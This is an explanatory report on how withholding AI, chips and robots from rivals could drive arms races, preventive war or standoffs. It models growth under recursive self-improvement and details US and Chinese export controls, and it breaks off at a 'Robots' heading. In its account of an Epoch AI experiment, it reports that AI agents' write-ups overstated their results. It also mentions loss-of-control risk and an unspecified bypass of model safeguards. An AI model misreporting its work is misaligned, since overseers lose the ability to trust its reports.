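# How denying rivals access to AI and robots could lead to an arms race, a war or a long standoff

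## The problem and the concepts it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which once took human thought, and robots are machines that do physical work with little human guidance. Together they can make a state richer, better at science and better armed, and a state that has them can refuse to share them. Suppose a state fills its factories, laboratories and armed forces with AI and robots. Its shipyards run through the night, its laboratory software plans and runs thousands of experiments a week, and its air force buys hundreds of thousands of drones. A rival of about the same size asks to buy the same machines and the software that runs them. The first state refuses and presses its allies to refuse as well.

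The rival then has five broad courses. It can try to catch up, by building its own industry or by copying and smuggling. It can accept decline and a smaller say in the world. It can bargain, for example by offering minerals or a limit on its own missiles in return for access or for a promise that the leader will never use its lead against it. Such a promise is hard to believe from a state that will be stronger next year (the commitment problem), which is one reason the rival might take a fourth course and attack while it still can. Or the two states may end up in a standoff, arming and watching each other for decades without a war or a settlement. A government can follow several of these courses at once, and a state that begins by trying to catch up may lose hope and turn to force.

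Companies can also withhold technology from competitors or foreign customers. This can raise the risk of war when a government orders the refusal, or when the customers' government blames the company's home state for it.

### The terms

*Access denial* means keeping a rival from buying, renting, copying or learning to make a technology that one's own side uses. The refusal in the case above is an example, and both the United States and China now practise forms of it. An *arms race* is a competition in which each side builds up its power because the other does, as Britain and Germany did with their navies before the First World War.

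In a *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard definition in 1978. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) gives the example of Germany in the First World War, which developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much. Scharre also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who cautions that making a rival less safe is not always a mistake, since it can deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival's response leaves the first state no better off than before, or worse.

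A state fights a *preventive war* when it attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The shut-out state in the opening case would be doing this if it bombed the leader's chip factories this year, under no immediate threat, because it expected to be helpless in ten years. A state makes a *preemptive attack* when it strikes first because its rival's attack seems imminent. The shut-out state would be doing this if it fired because its satellites showed the leader's missiles leaving their shelters. Fear of decline can motivate a preventive war years before either side prepares to attack.

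A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others and keep doing so. A state that could disarm every other nuclear power at no risk to itself would have one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the phrase in his book *Superintelligence*. Historical examples are hard to find. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the book, readers argued over whether the United States had such an advantage during the short period when only it had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second reader's argument is stronger if the standard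 is domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, points out that dominating the world may take far more than the power to destroy it, perhaps even safety from all future attacks.

A *standoff* is a lasting hostile balance in which neither side attacks, yields or disarms. The United States and the Soviet Union were in one for most of the Cold War.

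### How AI and robots differ from a weapon

Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it is a general-purpose technology that spreads through every industry, whereas a missile has one use. AI's civilian uses may matter more to national power in the long run than its military ones. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, income per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by 7 per cent in Russia, which did not. Europe's share of the world's manufacturing output rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent by 1900, while China's fell from roughly a third to 6 per cent and India's from about a quarter to less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

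Denying a state AI and robots can do it broader harm than denying it a particular missile. The state may fall behind in medicine, manufacturing and research, and its smaller economy will later weaken its army. The leader cannot easily withhold only the dangerous technology, because software that schedules a factory's deliveries can also schedule an army's. The rival may therefore think the leader wants to keep it poor, even if the leader only wants to keep a weapon from it.

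Most builders of AI and robots are private companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, counts this among the main differences between the two fields, since governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. *AI and Arms Races*, from CEPA, a think tank on European security, notes that the leading companies are not building weapons and measure their success in revenue and market share. Some companies do work with the military, however. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official describing a defence group that was already testing autonomous systems alongside companies and giving them live feedback. A government can also use civilian AI that it did not fund.

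AI is hard to count as well. Cold War analysts could compare numbers of missiles and aircraft. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may each conclude that they would win a war. Scharre said in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that nobody can tell which side has the better software for directing a swarm of drones without fighting. An inspector can count the drones on an airfield or the mechanical arms on an assembly line, but their worth depends on the software inside. Advanced chips are physical and come from few suppliers, which is why, as Hatz reports, many proposals for governing AI begin with them.

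### Whether "arms race" is the right name

In 2021 Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race, because AI is not a weapon and even the military competition in AI did not meet the usual definition. He took that definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. It requires the military spending of two or more states to grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than unrelated domestic pressures. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, normal; in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but they commonly require rapid growth in spending or forces.

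Scharre allowed that the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race on capabilities and interdependence, but not on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research and news service, estimated that US military research spending on AI was $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, which he considered dangerous. Armies might automate faster than they wished in order to keep up, or field untested systems because they believed they were in a race. When Rodriguez interviewed him four years later, he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and spoke of an "adoption competition", a contest over which armed forces learn to use the technology well.

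Six months after that interview, the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests and integrates autonomous systems, as part of its fiscal 2027 budget, DefenseScoop reported. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described it as apparently the largest one-year increase for any US defence programme or office. The office would take 3.6 per cent of the $1.5 trillion total request, which was 42 per cent above the current year's budget and far over Wallace's threshold.

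However, Congress must still approve the requested money. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that most of the group's money was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In October, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the start-up money for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command also depended on a reconciliation bill, and that the bill's passage was in doubt. The regular defence bill would provide much less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft, *Defense, 2027*, lists $3 billion in additional funds for the autonomous warfare group and $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems altogether. Yet the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense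 Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the bill's total the largest annual discretionary sum for defence in US history after inflation, though at 3.22 per cent of national output it is well below the Cold War average.

Even if Congress funded the April request in full, Wallace's condition about cause would still have to be met. One of the officials who presented the request cited drone fighting in Ukraine as the reason to buy, while the Senate committee listed China first among adversaries. A US budget is also not evidence of an abnormal rise in China's. Scharre's argument from spending was right for 2021. It now describes what the Pentagon wants less well, but it still largely holds for the money Congress has been ready to commit.

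In a sample made up only of works that draw on nuclear history, Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Many say "technology race" instead. They do accept that such a competition can include an arms race in military uses of AI. Hatz cites just a handful of works on this point, and given her sample, the finding describes only one part of the literature.

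Politicians are less careful. The Kroc Institute, a peace-studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, cites a January 2026 strategy in which Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth promised American "military AI dominance" and an "AI-first" fighting force. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and Senator Ted Cruz as using the race with China to argue for light regulation at home. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two countries are racing. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China, at least in public, does not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says people linked to the United States created and spread nearly all of the story that the two countries are racing. Even if that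 story is false, officials who believe it could do harm by starting a real race.

From here on, "arms race" has the wide meaning given earlier, in which each side builds up its power because the other does. Power includes chips, factories and research as well as weapons. Whether a build-up counts depends on the reason for it, whatever its size. A state that buys a million robots because its workforce is aging is not in an arms race, but one may well be if it builds its own chip industry because a rival has cut it off, even if it never buys a weapon. Motives are harder to establish than budgets, so this definition is harder to apply than one based on spending, and evidence must settle whether the United States and China fit it. Claims about weapons alone will use the term "military arms race".

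### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues write about a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as a capable person, and then to superintelligence, which would far surpass people. They see three dangers in it. A state that races may be overtaken, since at most one side can win and nothing guarantees that the winner will be the United States. The race may also lead to war, because it speeds up the automation of weapons, makes the balance of power hard to judge and adds to fears that the balance is shifting. Both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, which is new, is that people may lose control of the AI if it pursues goals that its makers never meant to give it and is too capable for anyone to stop.

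This report is about being overtaken and about war, and access denial connects the two. A leader withholds its technology so that its rival will not overtake it. If the policy works, the rival falls behind, as it feared, and the fear of falling behind is a classic motive for preventive war. Loss of control has a large literature of its own, so the report covers it only where it affects the contest between states, as when a government afraid of losing cuts short the testing of its AI.

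## How AI and robots could turn a small lead into a large one

A head start matters more when both sides are growing faster. If two economies each grow by 3 per cent a year, the one that is a year behind is about 3 per cent poorer. If both doubled every few months, being a year behind would leave the follower with a small fraction of the leader's output. AI and robots could push growth towards that faster rate, because they can do much of the work of making more AI and robots.

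### Lags and growth rates

Suppose two states start with equal output, but the leader doubles its output every year and the follower every two years. After t years the leader has grown by a factor of 2^t and the follower by 2^(t/2), so the leader produces 2^(t/2) times as much as the follower. That is twice as much after two years, four times as much after four and 32 times as much after ten. The follower also falls further behind in time. In year four it produces what the leader produced in year two, and in year ten what the leader produced in year five.

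If the follower copies everything the leader does three months late, and both double their output every year, the leader's output stays at about 1.19 (2^0.25) times the follower's, however long the contest lasts. If output doubles every month instead, three months is three doublings, and the leader has eight times as much. In general, the ratio is 2^(lag / doubling time). The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of the follower's.

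| Follower's lag | Output doubles every two years | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.09 | 1.19 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 2 | 4,096 |

No economy could double monthly for long, so the largest number in the table isn't a forecast. But the table shows when denying a rival access would hurt it most. A single three-month delay matters little at ordinary growth rates if the rival then grows as fast as before, but even a short delay is serious when growth is very fast. If the denial halves the rival's growth rate, the gap keeps widening.

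### AI that improves AI software

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement. It takes researchers, ideas to try, and *compute*, the processing power (mostly from advanced chips) that trains and runs AI. Suppose a company's AI systems write and run experiments until they find a training method that gets more ability out of the same chips. The company uses that method to train its next model, which is a better researcher or costs less to run, so the company can afford more copies. The new model then starts on the next experiments. This loop doesn't require building factories, so it could run faster than any that involves hardware.

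Whether it speeds up or fizzles out depends on two opposing effects. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets them out with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is how efficiently the software uses compute, dA/dt is how fast A improves, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their results. β is above 0 and allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. If AI does all the research, the labour available is the amount of compute, C, times the efficiency of the software. Putting CA in place of L gives:

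dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is above 1 and the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If β is larger, progress continues but the percentage growth rate falls.

Denying a rival access to chips would reduce its compute, C. If λ were one half, a value chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, a state with nine times the compute of a rival with equally good software would improve its software three times as fast. Keeping chips from a rival could therefore delay the rival and also slow its growth.

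Taken literally, an exponent above 1 means that A reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this, and he argues that even the mathematics makes it harder than it looks, because each round of improvement takes time. A could reach infinity only if this "generation time" shrank towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. An AI can redesign the tools around a fixed model in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same, and a better method of pre-training, the long first stage of making a model, takes months. Ord finds it plausible that growth instead speeds up as AI takes over from human researchers, settles at a fast but steady exponential rate, and levels off when the AI nears some limit.

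While growth is speeding up, a rival that stays three months behind the leader faces a widening gap in ability. Once the leader levels off, the rival catches up three months later, unless the leader has used its advantage in the meantime. The two may also face different limits. Ord lists chips and training data among the things that could stop growth early, and a state without the best chips might level off at a lower ability.

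Nobody has measured how fast the loop would run without people, but a common guess is ten times the human pace. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, who expect "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" if developers keep scaling AI up and do not agree to slow down. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Ord uses tenfold as an illustration and warns that it would be dangerous even if growth never accelerated further. At that pace, a rival three months behind would be missing research that once took two and a half years.

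### AI that improves chips and makes more of them

Rendall and colleagues extend the argument to hardware, drawing on a 2025 paper on types of intelligence explosion by Forethought's Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill. AI can help engineers design better chips and help manufacturers produce more of them. Both provide more compute, which can run more AI engineers to work on the next chips. This process requires engineering labour, chip factories, the machines that print circuits onto silicon, electricity and a great deal of money.

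In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme version, which Ord retells. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips in two years, and AI engineers that run on those chips then take over. The new chips make the engineers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

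In practice, each generation of chips has required more labour and capital than the last, and a factory needs some minimum time to bring a new one into production. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints today's finest circuits, would take decades. A better chip design for an existing factory should arrive much sooner, because it doesn't need a new manufacturing process. The safest starting estimate for the loop as a whole is the historical pace of roughly one doubling every two years. AI labour might shorten the doubling time, though a new factory would still take years to build.

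### Robots that build factories, power plants and more robots

A manufacturer that builds a second factory has to find people to run it, and workers can't be mass-produced. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and why most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. In his scenario, AI can do all the work people do, including controlling robots. Robots would then mine ore, build power plants, and make machine tools and more robots. Their output would go back into the same industries, without a shortage of labour to stop it.

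Binder estimates how fast AI and robots could expand the economy, using US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He assumes no new science and applies a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for finding the fastest rate at which an economy of interdependent industries can grow. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. One that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

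The start would be much slower, because today's economy has few suitable robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity production, which needs heavy investment, doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Investors would have a strong motive to fund this, since a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor at $30 an hour, would earn back its price in six weeks.

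The weak point is the premise, since Binder himself says that current AI is not close to doing everything people do. Some people think a few tasks will be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short again. That works for tasks that most people can learn, but a surplus of warehouse staff would do little to relieve a shortage of, say, lithography engineers.

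In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss the case for even faster growth, with doubling times of a week. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. The last phase needs technology that does not exist, so Binder's figure of one to two years is better grounded for a fully automated economy.

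For now robots multiply far more slowly. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, finds that production doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot and cannot rise much above that trend until new factories open. Most parts are easy enough to obtain. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gear unit that lets a motor move a joint slowly and with force. The supply of reducers limits the world to roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current output, although Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

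### Where the United States and China stand

American companies have the best AI models, but Chinese models are close behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Kimi is the strongest open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither figure includes models that companies haven't released, so the real gap between the two countries' laboratories may be different.

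The American lead in compute is larger. In its December 2026 study *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group, a firm that researches China's economy, expects the United States to have six or seven times the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027, or twelve times if Washington strictly enforces its controls.

China is far ahead in factory robots. The standard count comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), whose members include robot makers. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500, about a ninth as many. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 per cent of their home market. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counted 2,027,000 robots at work in China in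 2024, twice as many as three years before. Adding the 2025 installations, without subtracting any robots that factories scrapped, gives at most 2.4 million, a little under half of the world's 5 million. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's stock at about 4.5 times that of Japan, which has the second largest.

Relative to its workforce, however, China has fewer robots than the United States and less than a seventh as many as South Korea (IFR, 2026). The world's stock of robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double it in eight years, which does not suggest that robots are already building robots at an explosive rate. The IFR forecasts that the Chinese market will grow by only 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029, as Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*.

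So the United States is better placed to use AI to improve AI, while China is better placed to use robots to build factories. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win industrial dominance. China might do so if it obtained comparable models a few months after the Americans, because it could put them to work in a much larger robot industry while American firms were still waiting for their new factories. But China's advantage is smaller than its stock of two million industrial robots suggests. Most of them are arms that repeat motions an engineer programmed in advance, and better software would not turn them into general-purpose workers. China's suppliers of motors, gears and sensors, and the engineers who know how to make these parts cheaply, would be more useful than the existing robots.

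### Whether self-improving AI would give a decisive lead

Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have used AI for years to write code and tune how their chips run. In *full* recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group judges that this is not yet possible but may be near. People who advise Washington on technology disagree about what would happen once models could do this.

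Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and many supporters of tight controls on China think that full self-improvement could come within months and that the United States has a short time to use its lead in compute. Anthropic also considers the process dangerous enough to need speed limits, but thinks the United States can accept them only if something slows China too. By contrast, Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip company Nvidia, and others regard self-improvement as one more step in the ordinary development of AI. They expect gradual gains and think tighter controls would mainly encourage China to make its own chips. Both sides have interests at stake, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

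Recent tests support the view that AI cannot yet automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October experiment at Epoch AI in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The agents' own write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human technique.

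A single technique is a small sample, and models are changing fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported on tests by the evaluation group METR and added that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general ranking of AI ability.

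These experiments provide evidence about whether full self-improvement has begun, but much less about how large a lead it would give. Better measurements might not settle the size of the lead either. Ord shows that returns over any limited period cannot establish whether growth will explode, because weak returns can come before strong ones. He also points out that small differences affect how growth behaves near the borderline between explosive and non-explosive growth, while measurements of AI ability are rough.

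The two camps' forecasts are partly compatible, because growth could be gradual, in the sense that each month resembles the last, and still be fast enough to turn a three-month lead into an eightfold advantage. How long that advantage lasts would then depend largely on whether the follower can keep up by copying. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If so, the leader would have to prevent both theft and imitation to stay ahead. A decisive lead therefore requires both fast growth and good secrecy, which is a difficult combination but a possible one. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of facing a rival with such a lead may still act on the fear.

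### From output to armed force

An economy that can build more cars, ships and chips can also build more weapons. During the Cold War, American military planners used tables like Binder's to study how quickly industry could rearm. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in everything from artillery shells to drones. It would need no workers in its arms factories and fewer and fewer soldiers, so even a state with a small population could become militarily powerful.

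But several steps separate a rise in output from a stronger army. Officials have to decide what to buy, and legislators have to approve the money. Much of the Pentagon's huge drone request of April 2026 was still stuck at that second step months later. Firms convert factories or build new ones, engineers test the weapons, and officers work out how to use them and train their units. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, among them the political scientist James Fearon, who point out that even the most brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production. AI could shorten the engineering and perhaps the training, but it would do less to speed up the political decisions.

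Existing weapons also delay the change. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 24 years, so weapons built decades ago can still make up much of a country's arsenal. If arms production doubled every year, half of all the weapons a state had ever built would be less than a year old, so a large inherited stockpile would protect a follower only briefly.

A state that leads in output can still be militarily weaker for a while if its armed forces adopt new equipment more slowly than its rival's. In the earlier example, two states start with equal output, which doubles every year in one and every two years in the other. After four years, the leader has four times the follower's output. This calculation assumes that military strength is proportional to output, but only after a delay for procurement and training. If the delay is two years for both states, the leader's forces are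 only twice as strong as the follower's after four years. If it is three years for the leader and six months for the follower, the follower's forces are about 1.7 times as strong as the leader's at that point, and the leader's do not overtake them until five and a half years after the start.

The model leaves out nuclear weapons, which might protect the follower no matter how many drones its rival could build. It also assumes that a state's military strength simply reflects the size of its economy. Even so, for about five years the state with the slower-growing economy would have the stronger forces, and its leaders could see from the output figures that this lead would not last.

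## What each side now withholds: chips, models, robots and materials

The United States leads in advanced chips and AI models. China has the most robots and refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. Each government withholds part of what it has, mainly through *export controls*, rules that forbid certain sales or transfers abroad or require a licence for them. These rules are most effective at a *chokepoint*, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. For example, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's best AI chips, so government orders to a handful of firms can stop nearly all legal sales.

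### Chips sold to China

The current US controls began in October 2022. They restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a guide by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, tightened them a year later. It justified the change in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by saying that the technology would help China modernise its armed forces in ways that threatened the United States and its allies.

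In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a "presumption of denial", under which officials normally refuse a licence, with case-by-case review for some chips sold to China. To qualify for this review, a chip must score less than 21,000 for total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power, and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump had said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its newest.

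The seller also may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as it ships to customers in the United States, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. The sales may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The bureau wrote that it was acting to maintain America's "technological superiority", and that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This aim is broader than the one it gave in 2023. A Chinese official comparing the two documents could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to stay ahead in general, not only to keep certain weapons out of Chinese hands.

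In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had so far reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then China was restricting the chips too. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was issuing its own import licences. Buyers had to keep most of their US-approved allowance, up to 100,000 chips per company, outside the mainland.

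*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says that by November Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and was charging a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

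A Chinese company needs permission from both Washington and Beijing to buy an H200, and each government has reasons to refuse. Beijing restricts imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. Low sales are therefore a poor measure of how much Washington alone is withholding.

### Chips rented or made in other countries

A Chinese company can use chips without owning them or bringing them into China. For example, its engineers in Beijing can train a model over the internet on computers in Malaysia. This was legal until November 2026, even with Nvidia's best chips, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*.

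The bureau closed this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and those that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for systems that recommend products or videos.

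The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than the 100,000 that Washington was willing to let a single Chinese company buy. But rented chips could be newer than the H200, and American officials received no licence application showing who was using them.

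The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk there of *diversion*, which means moving controlled goods to a forbidden user through a permitted buyer or country. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The bureau says it will also consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

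The rule also covers foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Otherwise, a Chinese designer that could not buy Nvidia's chips might have a foundry in a third country make similar ones. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer or its parent company is from a country to which exporting such chips requires a licence. Companies that package finished chips face the same restriction.

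The bureau says it is concerned that rented computing power could be used to train models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the change as a way to stop people getting round the limits on physical shipments. According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order that changed the term.

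China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the commerce ministry said the curbs went against agreements between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The complaint about jurisdiction has some basis, since the rule can govern a contract between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer, even when a foreign manufacturer has built the American chip into its own equipment. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deals of this kind "contestable". The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

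### AI models

Software is harder to withhold selectively, as the US government found in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the order covered citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

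The reported trigger was the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards, which would have let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks that exploit them. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Otherwise, Mythos was available only to approved American institutions. Fable returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

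Legal commentators saw this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or copies of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The order did not target China in particular, and allies were among its loudest critics. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The order also showed every government how quickly Washington could cut off a foreign user, without notice or published criteria.

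OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes this and a June executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article treats the result as a licensing system in practice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have given the government a right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

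Yet the United States has no standing rule against exporting a model's weights. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule on remote access formally removed most of it, including the category for weights, which leaves the government only the power to send another letter.

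Chinese developers often publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but their government may soon limit this. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they plan to ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, China would prohibit exports of the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence or critical information systems. It could restrict exports of models that have certain world-leading abilities or at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

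Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, so the proposed restriction would matter for later models. The commerce ministry said the plan would prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw it partly as a response to Western rules on foreign technology. Whether the restriction would stop a company from posting weights online depends on how the ministries define an export.

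### Robots

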